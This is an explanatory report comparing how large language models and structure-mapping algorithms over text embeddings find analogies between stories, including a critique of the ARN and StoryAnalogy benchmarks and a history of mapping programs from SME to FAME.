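# Analogical reasoning in large language models compared with structural mapping over text embeddings

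## What an analogy is, and the two kinds of system compared

An analogy is a similarity in how the parts of two situations relate, whether or not the parts themselves are alike. For example, an atom resembles a solar system because light bodies circle a heavy one that attracts them, although an electron has almost nothing in common with a planet. People use analogies to explain new ideas, solve unfamiliar problems and persuade one another. Researchers in artificial intelligence study them partly because people can use them to apply knowledge from one setting to another, which is a large part of generalising.

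This report compares how well two methods find different kinds of analogy between texts. One is to give the texts to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and ask which of them are analogous. The other is to run an explicit algorithm that splits two texts into parts, pairs the parts and scores the pairing, using lists of numbers called embeddings to represent the meaning of each part.

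*Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods directly and found mixed results for small language models, those with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Asking the model worked better on near analogies, where the two stories also look alike, while mapping worked better on a set of very short stories. On far analogies, where the stories share a structure and little else, even the best results from both methods were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

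Much larger models do far better when asked directly. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) had models rank 20 candidate stories by how well each paralleled a given story. They scored the rankings by mean average precision, which reaches 1 when every true analogy ranks above every other story. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored about 0.35, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, two commercial models from late 2025, scored about 0.82. These scores cover near and far analogies together, but the gap is too wide to leave model size out of any conclusion.

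### Structure-mapping theory

Most work on analogy, in psychology and in computing, starts from structure-mapping theory. The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed it in *Structure-Mapping* (1983), which argues that an analogy's strength depends on the relations its two sides share, not on how many features they have in common. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to drive something else. The analogy is no stronger because both tend to be cylindrical, and no weaker because they differ in size. Similarly, "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400" is no worse an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4", though 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

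The theory describes any situation in terms of objects, attributes and relations. The sun and a planet are objects. An attribute is a property of a single object, such as the sun being yellow. A relation connects two or more objects, as in "the planet revolves around the sun." Some relations connect other relations, and Gentner calls these higher-order. For example, "causes" is a higher-order relation when it connects "the sun attracts the planet" to "the planet revolves around the sun."

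Drawing an analogy means carrying structure from a base, the situation that supplies the knowledge, to a target, the situation to which someone applies it. A person first matches each object in the base with one in the target. In the analogy between the solar system and the atom, the sun is matched with the nucleus and the planet with the electron. The person then drops the objects' attributes, such as the sun's yellow color, and tries to keep the relations between objects, preferring relations that belong to a connected system. Gentner calls this preference the systematicity principle.

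The third rule explains why people carry over some relations between two objects and not others, which the other two rules cannot explain. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, but people carry only the first relation over to the atom. Gentner's explanation is that mass belongs to a system. If the pull between sun and planet weakened, the distance between them would grow, and if the planet were the heavier body, the sun would circle it. One set of equations connects these quantities. The force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance, and it also equals each body's mass times its own acceleration. These equations do not include temperature, and they keep their form when the nucleus and electron replace the sun and planet and electric charges replace the masses in the force law.

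Gentner's rules often favor causal knowledge. Take "heat is like water", said of a warm house in winter. A listener might know that a vessel of water has a lid, and also that a punctured vessel leaks. The leak makes the better analogy because it involves a cause and an effect. But Gentner chose not to write a preference for causes into the theory, because analogies can also convey spatial or mathematical structure. Her rules use only the form of a description, not its content. This makes them general, but their results depend heavily on whoever wrote the description. She noted that a logician can always rewrite a relation as an attribute, so the description has to follow the way people think about the situation. A machine that starts from raw text has no such description.

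Another condition that matters for the algorithms is that the pairing is usually one to one, so each object has a single partner, though Gentner allowed exceptions. In *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, a 2026 review, Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas trace a softer version of this condition to the psychologist Keith Holyoak and the philosopher Paul Thagard, who treated one-to-one pairing as a preference that other considerations can outweigh. The solar system has eight planets and a hydrogen atom has one electron, but the analogy still holds because one can group the planets and treat them as a single part.

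### Near and far analogies

Two situations can be alike in their relations, on the surface (in topic, characters, setting or wording), in both ways, or in neither.

| Case | Surface similarity | Relational similarity | Gentner's 1983 term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near analogy | High | High | Literal similarity | Another star with planets is like our solar system |
| Far analogy | Low | High | Analogy | The atom is like our solar system |
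| Surface resemblance only | High | Low | Mere appearance | A sunflower looks like the sun |
| No resemblance | Low | Low | Anomaly | Coffee is like the solar system |

In 1983, Gentner used the word "analogy" only for what most researchers now call a far analogy. She described analogy and literal similarity as lying on a continuum, since two situations can share more or fewer attributes. Gentner and Markman (1997), in *Structure Mapping in Analogy and Similarity*, argued that people use the same process of aligning structure for both.

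Surface similarity still influences people a good deal, mainly when they have to think of the analogy themselves. In the encyclopedia entry *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) describes an experiment in which participants had to argue a case by analogy and could draw on popular films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70% brought up the film when the case resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when the case shared only its structure. Recalling a parallel from memory is a separate skill from recognising one on the page, and the story tests for machines mostly involve recognition because they supply the candidate stories.

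In those tests, a base story comes with one right answer and one or more wrong ones, called distractors. *ARN* (Analogical Reasoning on Narratives; Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of this kind that pairs both near and far analogies with both near and far distractors. Near stories resemble the base story on the surface, and far ones do not. The hardest combination is a far analogy with a near distractor, because the surface similarities all point to the wrong story.

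Khojasteh and colleagues took an item of that hardest type from the benchmark. In the base story, Johnny has too many projects and short deadlines. He is stressed but keeps working as hard as he can, and his boss notices and offers him a raise. One candidate target is also about trouble at work but ends in rejection. The other starts with a painful breakup. After a period of despair, a woman reluctantly goes to a party and meets someone new, and two years later they are still together.

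The breakup story is the analogy. Johnny's workload corresponds to the breakup, his stress to her despair, his carrying on to her going to the party, and his raise to the lasting relationship. The workplace story shares Johnny's setting but has a rejection in place of his raise. The match is looser than the one between atom and solar system, because Johnny's boss rewards work he has seen, while nobody rewards the woman for turning up at a party. A reader who sums up both stories as "things came right after a hard time" will see the analogy at once, but one who sums up the first as "effort earned its reward" has some reason to hesitate. Whether the parts match depends on how general the description is, and this is as much a difficulty for machines as for readers.

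Other items test causal order. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (Inani, Kabra and colleagues, 2025) uses 18 story sets that Gentner and two colleagues published in 1993. In one, a principal raises his own salary but refuses the teachers a raise, and an angry teacher sets fire to his office in revenge. Both candidate target stories involve a sailor who wants leave, a captain who announces that he is taking a vacation while the crew must stay aboard, and dynamite in the captain's cabin. In the true analogy, the sailor reacts to the announcement. In the false one, he tries to blow up the cabin out of impatience before the announcement. The people and most of the events are the same in both stories, so only the higher-order relation, what caused what, distinguishes them.

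### Asking a model and mapping the parts

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to continue a text piece by piece. To use one as a judge of analogies, a researcher writes a prompt containing the stories and an instruction. Inani and colleagues told their models to "predict which of the target stories is more analogous to the source story" and to reply with "Story A" or "Story B". The model generates its reply as it would any other continuation, and no separate step takes the stories apart or records which events correspond. If the network matches parts of the stories, it does so internally, and the reply alone does not show it.

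A zero-shot prompt contains the instruction and the texts but no solved examples, while a few-shot prompt adds some. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. A prompt can be both zero-shot and chain-of-thought, so the labels in results are easy to misread. Khojasteh and colleagues compared their mapping algorithm with two prompts, neither of which included solved examples. Under the prompt they label "zero-shot", the model returned only the number of its chosen story, and under the one they label "chain-of-thought", it reasoned in writing first. Both prompts listed each story's events and told the model to compare the events by abstract meaning, role and position in the story, but no procedure ensured that the model followed these instructions.

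A text embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents a piece of text. A neural network computes it, and training pushes the network to give similar lists to texts that people use in similar ways. The usual measure of how alike two embeddings are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them when one treats each list as an arrow in space:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

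The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and the bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths. The lists (1, 2) and (2, 4) score 1 because their arrows point the same way, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 0.96, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 0. The lowest possible score is −1, for arrows that point in opposite directions.

Phrases with opposite meanings do not produce opposite arrows, though. Khojasteh and colleagues observe that "reward for hard work" and "rejection after hard work" can score as highly similar because they share words, yet Johnny's story depends on the difference between them. Comparing whole stories using one embedding per story has the same weakness. On the 18 story sets, Inani and colleagues found that the base was closer to the true analogy 78% of the time, while people chose the true analogy 84.7% of the time. But the differences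 in similarity were small, and their size was unrelated to how easy people found an item. On the benchmark's hardest items, Sourati and colleagues found that picking the story with the closer embedding was right 1% of the time. Some of that failure comes from the test's design, because they chose each far analogy for its distance from the base, as measured by embeddings of the same type.

Mapping two texts explicitly means comparing them part by part. A program divides each text into units, such as events, scores the possible pairs across the two texts, and assembles a combination in which no unit is paired twice. The total score measures how well the texts match, and the program picks the candidate with the highest total. Anyone can inspect the pairs to see, for example, whether the program matched Johnny's raise with the lasting relationship or with something else. The classic program of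 this kind, the Structure-Mapping Engine of 1989, implements Gentner's theory, but its input must be formal statements about objects and relations, so it cannot process a story directly. Khojasteh and colleagues' system, YARN, handles stories by using a language model to turn each one into short event phrases and then into more general labels, such as "work reward" for Johnny's raise. An algorithm then pairs the results by cosine similarity. Both sides of their comparison therefore use a language model, but on one side the model does the matching and on the other the algorithm does.

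Scoring pairs by embeddings also departs from Gentner's theory, which assumes that relations carry over unchanged, so that "attracts" in the base must match "attracts" in the target. She argued that if similar relations were enough, their similarity would have to be explained by the similarity of their components, and so on without end. Comparing embeddings avoids this regress by producing a similarity score directly. But the score may measure similarity of wording rather than of relations, and the two diverge in far analogies.

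## How the story tests are built and what they reward

Most of the direct evidence on the two methods comes from two story tests, ARN and a set of 360 multiple-choice questions. The tests use different rules for which stories count as analogous. Quirks in how their makers picked the right and wrong answers can also raise or lower a system's score for reasons that have little to do with analogy.

### Stories written to fit proverbs

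The stories in ARN come from *ePiC* (Ghosh and Srivastava, 2021), for which 166 paid crowd workers wrote ten short stories for each of 250 English proverbs taken from websites. The stories had to be realistic, preferably under 100 words, and illustrate the proverb without using its wording. For "prevention is better than cure", one story is about a student who puts off his assignments until they are all due, and another is about an epidemic that kills people who refuse to wash their hands. Stories for the same proverb share few words. On a scale from 0 (no shared words) to 1 (identical vocabularies), their average overlap is 0.107, compared with 0.098 for stories written for different proverbs.

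Ghosh and Srivastava treated two stories as similar if they illustrated the same proverb. Sourati and colleagues built ARN on that rule, so two stories in it are analogous if they share a proverb and not analogous otherwise. They merged proverbs that mean the same thing, which left 223, and rewrote stories that did not fit their proverb.

To measure surface similarity, the researchers had GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, list each story's characters, relationships, actions, goals and locations. A graduate student checked the lists for 100 stories and found that more than 94% of the entries appeared in the text. The researchers then used embeddings to compare stories on each of these five elements, and counted an overlap wherever the cosine similarity passed a threshold they had set by hand. A story with a different proverb from the base was a near distractor if it had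 three or more overlaps with the base, and a far distractor if it had fewer. This produced 254 pairs of a base and a near distractor, and 294 pairs of a base and a far distractor.

Each pair appears in two items, once with a far analogy as the right answer and once with a near analogy. For the far analogy, Sourati and colleagues chose the story with the base's proverb whose embedding was farthest from the base's. The collection had no near analogies because the workers' stories for any one proverb differ so much, so GPT-3.5 drafted them and the researchers edited the drafts. The result is 1,096 items in four partitions.

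In one item with a far analogy and a far distractor, Bob shares a spreadsheet, each of his colleagues changes something, and the spreadsheet ends up unusable. The analogy is about a couple who each salt the same dinner until nobody can eat it, and the distractor is about a woman who takes up exercise after breast cancer. When both candidates are near, the differences between them are smaller. In one such item, a parent hears nothing from a daughter at college and concludes that she must be fine. In the analogy, another parent is also reassured by not hearing from a child, while in the distractor a son stops calling because he no longer thinks about his mother.

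### What people and embeddings score

| Analogy | Distractor | Items | People | Picking the closer embedding | Picking the farther embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Far | 294 | 98.6% | 84.3% | 15.7% |
| Near | Near | 254 | 97.2% | 71.5% | 28.5% |
| Far | Far | 294 | 96.8% | 12.6% | 87.4% |
| Far | Near | 254 | 91.4% | 1.0% | 99.0% |

The first two columns of scores come from Sourati and colleagues, and the last is 100% minus the embedding score.

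The human scores come from two research assistants, who both answered 120 items, 30 from each partition. With about 60 answers per partition, the drop from 98.6% to 91.4% is a difference of roughly four answers, which is weak evidence that people find the last partition harder. There is better evidence that people can tell from the stories alone which ones belong to the same proverb. The two assistants agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.865 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and most of their disagreements came from a mistake by one of them.

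Choosing the story with the closer embedding is correct 84.3% of the time in the easiest partition and 1% in the hardest. This baseline uses the same embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, that Sourati and colleagues used to choose the far analogies, so the drop doesn't prove that embeddings capture topic and miss structure.

If the embeddings carried no information about proverbs, the baseline would be expected to score about 10% or less, not 50%. A proverb with ten stories leaves nine possible partners for the base, and the far analogy is the most distant of the nine. The baseline gets the item right only if the distractor is even more distant, which happens one time in ten when the distractor is drawn at random. The chance is smaller for proverbs with more stories, and some merged proverbs have as many as 40. The baseline's actual score against far distractors was 12.6%, which is close to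 this estimate. Its odds are worse against near distractors, because the same model's measurements also helped to select those for their closeness to the base.

So the 1% is mostly a result of how the stories were selected. The original collection gives a fairer idea of what embeddings pick up, because nobody had chosen its stories for their distance. Ghosh and Srivastava took 1,000 of these stories, each of which shared its proverb with three others, and used a model of the same family to find each story's nearest neighbor. The neighbor had the same proverb 6.6% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a random pick. Embeddings of whole stories therefore carry some information about the moral, but far too little to rely on.

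The selection also creates a shortcut. Always picking the story less similar to the base, by this model's measure, would score about 93% on far analogies, close to the 94% that the two assistants averaged. Sourati and colleagues point out the shortcut for the hardest partition and argue that a language model that sees each item on its own is very unlikely to adopt it. That seems right for a prompted model, but when designers tune a system on ARN, anything that reduces the influence of surface similarity will raise the far scores, whether or not the system finds structure. The shortcut scores only 57% on ARN as a whole, so a gain on far analogies is better evidence that a system finds structure if its near score does not fall.

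YARN may have the opposite problem. It compares events with a smaller embedding model from the same software library, so the choice of far analogies probably puts it at a disadvantage too, though it is hard to guess how large.

### Near analogies drafted by a machine

To make a near analogy, Sourati and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for synonyms of the elements the new story was meant to share with the base. They then asked it to write a story of four to eight sentences that used these synonyms and reached the proverb's conclusion without quoting the proverb. The stories often failed to convey the proverb's point, so the researchers went through the drafts by hand.

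Half of ARN's items set a machine-drafted right answer against a wrong answer written by a crowd worker, and the two kinds of prose are easy to tell apart. In one base story, written in a worker's shaky English, Maria brings her friend Jucy a perfume from abroad, and Jucy wants something better. The near analogy, about two lifelong buddies who find a treasure in a forest, opens with "Once upon a time", as does another that McGovern and colleagues print, about a presenter named Lily. When they reused ARN for their ranking test, they first filtered the stories for grammatical acceptability. Only 872 of 1,315 remained, so good grammar is scarce enough among these stories that it can be a clue to the right answer.

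A system could exploit this without reading the base story, by choosing whichever candidate reads more like a language model's writing. Researchers could easily check for this by hiding the base story and seeing whether the system still finds the right answer more than half the time.

The other cue is a stated moral. GPT-3.5 had instructions to end where the proverb ends, and its stories tend to spell the lesson out. The two buddies realize that they should cherish their luck without questioning its imperfections. The base story about the perfume also ends with a lesson, that Jucy should be content with what Maria gives her. A system that compared only the last sentences of the stories would get this item right. High scores on near analogies could therefore come from at least three things besides a grasp of structure: shared topic, machine-like style and an openly stated lesson. The embedding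 baseline scored 84.3% and 71.5% from resemblance alone.

### StoryAnalogy and its 360 questions

The second test comes from *StoryAnalogy* (Cheng, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 24,388 pairs of very short stories, usually two sentences each. Analogies are rare in ordinary text (about 3% of a scientific corpus, by one estimate cited in the paper), so the researchers had OpenAI's language model text-davinci-003 write them. The model either received a story and wrote an analogous one, or received two pairs of words, such as "word" and "language" with "note" and "music", and wrote both stories.

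For each pair, five crowd workers then rated how similar the entities and topics were, and five rated how well the relations lined up, both on a scale from 0 to 3. For example, a stream that becomes a river and keeps to its path, paired with a child who becomes an adult and goes on maturing, scored 0.6 for entities and 2.8 for relations. The raters agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.47 and 0.42, but averaging their scores reduces some of the noise. Unlike with ARN's rule, people judged the alignment of each pair directly.

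StoryAnalogy-MCQ, the multiple-choice version, uses only pairs that scored below 1 for entities and above 2 for relations, so every right answer is a far analogy in this report's terms. Each question has three distractors, two of them random stories and the third a near distractor that Cheng and colleagues chose for its similar nouns. They dropped one source of everyday stories because its questions were poor, which left 360 questions. People answered 85.7% correctly, while random guessing would get 25%.

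In one question, acid in rainwater breaks down rock, and plants grow in the rock. In the right answer, salty ocean water erodes metal, and corals thrive on the metal. In the near distractor, plant roots and plant acids break up rock. The random distractors are about a growing population and a recycling collection.

That question also shows a weakness that Khojasteh and colleagues found in the test. The base and the right answer share a sentence pattern, in which a liquid does something to a material and a living thing then does something in or on that material. The other options have different patterns. In a similar example from Khojasteh and colleagues, a judge passes sentence and the convict faces the consequences, while a doctor makes a diagnosis and the treatment begins. They argue that a person or a model could often pick the answer by grammar alone. This might be common because of how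 Cheng and colleagues made the pairs. A model that writes one story as a parallel to another will often keep its sentence structure, and the distractors come from elsewhere.

To support the argument, Khojasteh and colleagues report a preliminary experiment. They converted each story into an Abstract Meaning Representation, a graph that records who did what to whom, and chose the candidate whose graph needed the fewest changes to match the base's. This method scored about 0.6, well above YARN's best score of 0.46. The method did worse on ARN.

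They take the result as a sign that the questions reward grammatical similarity, but it may reflect similarity in relations instead. The graphs leave out much of grammar, such as word order, and keep the actions and participants, which are close to the relations and objects in Gentner's theory. Two-sentence stories written as parallels usually share both a sentence pattern and a set of relations, so this experiment cannot show which of the two a method is matching. One way to find out would be to reword the right answers so that they keep their meaning but lose the base story's sentence pattern. Until then, a good score on StoryAnalogy-MCQ shows that a system can match small arrangements of actions and participants, possibly by their form alone.

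### Whether a shared moral is a shared structure

Structure-mapping theory does not mention morals, so ARN's rule needs a separate justification. Sourati and colleagues argue that a proverb gives "an abstract summary of the causal structure of a narrative". If so, two stories that fit the same proverb must share that structure.

Some items fit this defense well. In one, a ferocious-looking dog barks at a deaf man but lets him walk past. In the analogous story, a boy who lost an election for class president keeps threatening the winner, who remembers the same threats from last year and knows they are empty. The dog corresponds to the loser and the barking to the threats, and no harm follows in either story. One could write out these correspondences as Gentner would.

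The original collection also contains some support. Ghosh and Srivastava asked workers to mark which part of a story corresponded to which part of its proverb, and the workers found about two matches per story. If the parts of two stories each line up with the parts of one proverb, they line up with each other. Two matches give only a little structure, though, and Sourati and colleagues did not use these markings when they built ARN.

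Khojasteh and colleagues reject the defense. They argue that a reader may arrive at a moral by drawing an analogy, but drawing the analogy means aligning relations and sequences of events, and two stories can support the same moral without that alignment. They found three patterns in the ARN items.

| What the two stories share | Example from ARN | Does one-to-one mapping suit it? |
|---|---|---|
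| The same sequence of events | Johnny's hard work earns him a raise; a woman goes to a party after a breakup and finds a lasting relationship | Yes |
| Only the outcome | An engineer who lost his job through illness struggles for months and finally earns enough in a day to feed his family; another engineer takes up freelance work and steadily builds an income | No |
| The same rule, shown through opposite events | A pastor preaches to others, neglects his own children, and sees them grow up as unbelievers; a devout father takes his children to worship and passes on his faith | No |

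The stories of the pastor and the father show the difficulty best. An algorithm that pairs events will have to match neglect with attention, and lost faith with faith passed on. If it works well, it will score these pairs as bad matches and reject the right answer. But the two stories share a causal rule, that children's faith depends on what their father does at home. The rule carries over intact when it is described as "how much guidance the children get affects what they believe", but not when it is described event by event. As with Gentner's own examples, the result depends on how someone writes the description, and YARN describes stories event by event.

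Khojasteh and colleagues give examples of the patterns but do not count them, so it is unclear how much of ARN one-to-one mapping cannot handle. Their examples of the second and third patterns also share many surface details (both engineers work on wireless firmware, and both fathers are religious men with children), so these examples alone do not explain low scores on far analogies. However, other evidence suggests that opposites occur throughout the collection. Ghosh and Srivastava found that stories for a single proverb vary widely in how positive or negative they are, and that a story's tone correlates only weakly with its proverb's (0.35).

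Khojasteh and colleagues also tried scoring matches with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. In early tests it reached 0.6 on far analogies with near distractors, better than anything else they had tried. They see this as support for the idea that ARN mixes several patterns. A simpler explanation is that a method sensitive to contradiction is good at ruling out distractors. In Johnny's item, the wrong story is the one where the boss refuses a raise, and "refused a raise" contradicts "offered a raise" in a way that embeddings tend to miss. This sensitivity would help even if every item in the partition followed the first pattern.

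A less obvious problem is that ARN treats some relations as surface features. Its five surface elements include the characters' actions and the relationships between characters, which Gentner would count as relations. Sourati and colleagues have a reason for this choice, since Gentner also held that isolated relations matter less than connected systems of them. But their far analogies are the same-proverb stories that resemble the base story least in every respect an embedding can capture, including the events. This procedure may well have favored pairs with little in common except the moral. If so, the far items are hard for mapping algorithms partly because the stories have less in common to map.

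In the 18 story sets from psychology, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) also uses, the right and wrong stories differ only in their causal relations, so a system cannot pass by preferring the less familiar setting. The test is small because psychologists wrote the sets by hand.

In a 2026 competition on story similarity, one of the SemEval language-understanding tasks, the moral is only part of what makes two stories similar. *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), an entry in the competition, reports that the organizers define similarity by abstract theme, course of action and outcome. Their guidelines warn that stories with similar themes can have opposite outcomes, and that systems must tell such stories apart. By that standard, the stories of the pastor and the devout father would match in theme but differ in outcome, whereas ARN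 labels them analogous.

Newer work has nevertheless adopted ARN's definition. McGovern and colleagues abandoned the two-choice format because they found it trivially solvable in early trials, which is hard to reconcile with the near-chance scores of 8-billion-parameter models on far analogies. Their ranking test still counts a candidate as correct when it has the same proverb as the base. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 score high on this test, so large models are good at grouping stories by their moral, but the scores do not show whether they do it by matching the stories' parts.

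## Mapping algorithms, from hand-written structures to embeddings

Long before large language models, researchers wrote programs that map one situation onto another. For the early programs, people had to describe each situation in a logical notation. Later programs need only two lists of words or two plain texts, because they draw the relations from large collections of writing and compare them as lists of numbers. These advances also made it easier for a program to find a plausible mapping by comparing the parts of two situations but not how those parts relate.

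### The Structure-Mapping Engine

In *The Structure-Mapping Engine* (1989), Brian Falkenhainer, Kenneth Forbus and Dedre Gentner described a program, SME for short, that carries out Gentner's theory. Its input is two descriptions made up of statements such as attracts(sun, planet), which means that the sun attracts the planet. One statement can contain others, so the notation can express what causes what. Turney (2008), in *The Latent Relation Mapping Engine*, and Jacob, Shani and Shahaf (2023), in *FAME*, reprint the descriptions that SME received for the solar system and the atom. These are the main statements:

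| Solar system (base) | Atom (target) |
|---|---|
| greater(mass(sun), mass(planet)) | greater(mass(nucleus), mass(electron)) |
| attracts(sun, planet) | attracts(nucleus, electron) |
| revolve-around(planet, sun) | revolve-around(electron, nucleus) |
| greater(temperature(sun), temperature(planet)) | |
| cause(greater mass and attraction, revolving) | |
| cause(gravity between the masses, attraction) | cause(opposite charges, attraction) |

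SME starts by pairing individual statements. Two statements can pair only if they have the same relation name, and their contents must then pair up in order. Matching attracts(sun, planet) with attracts(nucleus, electron) therefore pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron. Quantities with different names can pair if they occupy the same place in matched statements. Temperature can therefore pair with mass, so the atom's "greater" statement can match either the sun's greater mass or its higher temperature.

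Next, SME merges these local matches into the largest mappings it can build without giving any element two partners. The statements about mass, attraction and revolving all pair the sun with the nucleus, so they fit together. The temperature and mass statements both match the atom's only "greater" statement, so a mapping can include just one of them. The "cause" statements in the last row can't pair, because the cause is gravity in one and opposite charges in the other.

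SME then scores each mapping. Every match gets some points and passes a share of them down to the matches inside it, so a pair of objects accumulates points from all the matched statements above it. Larger connected structures pass down more points, which is how SME implements Gentner's systematicity principle. By that principle, mass is a better match than temperature.

Finally, SME finds base statements that connect to the mapping but have no partner, and rewrites them with the target's objects. The atom's description includes the nucleus's greater mass, the attraction and the revolving, but no causal link between them. The base has that link, so SME can propose that the electron revolves around the nucleus because the nucleus is heavier and attracts it. *Neural Analogical Matching* (2020) lists three parts of SME's output: the pairs, the proposed inferences and a score. The inferences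 can be wrong. Applying the same step to the base's last statement would suggest that gravity draws the electron to the nucleus, but that attraction is almost entirely electrical.

The main limit of SME is that someone has to write the statements. David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1992 that this is the hard part of finding an analogy, and that in descriptions like these "the common structure is immediately apparent". In the table, whoever described the atom used the same relation names as for the solar system. Had they written "orbits" for the electron, that statement would not have matched. *Probabilistic Analogical Mapping With Semantic Relation Networks* (Lu, Ichien and Holyoak, 2022) makes a similar point about programs that treat relations as bare symbols, for which "harm" is no more similar to "injure" than to "heal". Designers can allow matches between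 relations that are close together in a ready-made classification, but someone has to build that classification.

Forbus, Gentner and their colleagues later used software to produce some of SME's input from sketches, physical models and text. Turney objected that these systems still needed a great deal of hand-written knowledge. The sketching system relied on more than 58,000 hand-coded concepts, and the text reader on more than 28,000 phrase patterns.

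### Relations counted from a corpus

Turney had pointed out in an earlier paper, *Similarity of Semantic Relations*, that every connection in a mapping implies that two relations are similar, but that SME had only a rudimentary way to measure this similarity. His Latent Relation Mapping Engine (LRME) replaces the hand-written statements with a similarity measure that it calculates from text.

LRME takes two lists with the same number of terms. For the solar system and the atom, one list contains "sun", "planet", "gravity", "attracts" and three others, and the other contains their seven counterparts in a scrambled order. The program searches 50 billion words of web pages for short phrases that contain two terms from the same list. It turns these phrases into patterns by replacing the two terms with X and Y and some of the other words with wild cards. For example, "a sun centered solar system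 illustrates" produces patterns such as "X centered Y". Each pair of terms gets a list of numbers, one for each pattern, showing how much more often the pair occurs in that pattern than chance would predict. Turney kept 33,240 patterns, compressed them to 300 numbers per pair and compared the pairs by cosine similarity. By this measure, sun and planet are related in the way nucleus and electron are if writers use similar words around both pairs.

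To score a mapping, LRME adds up these similarities over every two terms in the base:

relation score = sum over all pairs of terms a and b of sim(a : b, M(a) : M(b))

Here M(a) is the term's partner in the target. The program calculates this score for every possible one-to-one mapping and picks the mapping with the highest score. Seven terms allow 5,040 mappings and nine allow 362,880, so this search works only for short lists.

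Turney tested LRME on 20 problems with five to nine terms each. Ten were scientific analogies, such as the one between water flow and heat transfer, and ten were common metaphors, such as the one between war and argument. LRME paired 91.5% of the terms correctly and 22 of his colleagues averaged 87.6%, but the difference was not statistically significant. A random mapping gets one term right on average regardless of the list's length, or about 15% on these problems.

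He also tried mapping the terms by their own similarity, ignoring relations:

parts score = sum over all terms a of sim(a, M(a))

The best of seven similarity measures reached 55.9% this way. Adding part-of-speech labels, which Turney assigned by hand using his knowledge of the right answers, raised the best result to 76.8%, still significantly below LRME.

Turney's explanation is that relations constrain one another, while parts do not. If a seven-term mapping has two partners swapped by mistake, two of the seven entries in the parts score change, but 11 of the 21 entries in the relation score change, because every pair that involves either term is wrong. To test this explanation, he drew 200 sets of three terms from the 20 problems and mapped each set twice, once on its own and once together with the other terms in its problem. Only the three drawn terms were scored. With the extra terms,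 LRME's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 97.3%, while the best parts-only method did not benefit (88.0% without them and 87.0% with them).

### Relations learned from examples

Probabilistic Analogical Mapping (PAM), the system of Lu and colleagues, also starts from lists of terms. It represents each term by an embedding from word2vec, a 2013 method that learns from which words occur near each other. It represents the relation between each pair of terms by a separate list of numbers. A model trained on examples of 135 relations, such as category and member, part and whole, or opposites, computes this list. The list contains the probability that the pair stands in each of these relations or their reverses, and the probability that the first term plays the first role. The pair "love" and "hate" resembles "hot" and "cold" because both pairs score high as opposites, though the words themselves have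 little in common.

PAM's score adds the two kinds of similarity:

total = relation score + α × parts score

The constant α sets how much the parts count. PAM starts by matching every base term equally to every target term, then repeatedly strengthens the matches that agree with the others while keeping each term's matches summing to 1. This avoids trying every mapping. Over 500 rounds, the match strengths move toward 0 or 1, so PAM favors one-to-one pairings without strictly requiring them. PAM also gives more weight to distinctive relations, because a base relation that resembles many target relations is little help in deciding which terms belong together.

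Lu and colleagues tested this on 132 problems in which people or programs had to match three words with three others, for example "mammal", "dog" and "beagle" with "weapon", "gun" and "rifle". "Weapon" and "gun" could correspond to "mammal" and "dog" or to "dog" and "beagle", so the solver has to consider all three relations. PAM got all three words right in 83% of problems and people in 74%, while guessing would succeed one time in six. An exhaustive search that used the same relation data but weighted all relations equally reached 69%. Setting α to 0.1, which gives the parts little weight, worked best in this task.

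On Turney's 20 problems, PAM paired 85% of the terms correctly, which was below LRME. It still scored 77% when Lu and colleagues removed the relations and kept only the word embeddings. In 2008 relations had added about 36 percentage points over the best unaided parts-only method, while in PAM they added 8, or roughly 11 of the 140 terms. The methods differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but embeddings of single words had become good enough to solve most of a test that Turney designed to require relations. Some of the terms were also easy to pair because the matching words were identical, such as "attracts" in the solar system problem and "memory" in the one about computers and minds.

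### Relations from texts and language models

The program in *Life is a Circus and We are the Clowns* (Sultan and Shahaf, 2022) takes whole texts as input, such as an explanation of how the heart works and another of how a pump works, and finds the entities itself. It uses software that turns sentences into questions and answers, so "the heart pumps blood" gives "What pumps something?" with the answer "the heart", and "What does something pump?" with the answer "blood". Entities that answer similar questions are good candidates for a pair. The program would pair blood with water because both answer "What does something pump?", and it builds a full mapping from such pairs.

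Sultan and Shahaf's program found the correct mappings 87% of the time for procedural texts and 94% of the time for stories from the psychology literature, and it was robust to paraphrasing. There is no single chance rate to compare these figures with, because the number of possible mappings depends on which entities the program extracts. Sultan and Shahaf also ran it on a large collection in which only 3% of text pairs were analogous, and 79% of the pairs it picked out were real analogies. This kind of test was harder than matching two lists already known to be analogous, because the program had to reject most pairs.

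FAME (Flexible Analogy Mapping Engine) goes back to entity names as input. Given "sun" and "Earth" on one side and "nucleus" and "electrons" on the other, it has to find how the entities on each side are related. It draws short relation phrases from three databases of facts, from Google's suggested completions for questions such as "How does Earth … Sun", and from GPT-3, an early large language model. For Earth and sun, this might produce "revolves around", "circles around" and "is attracted to".

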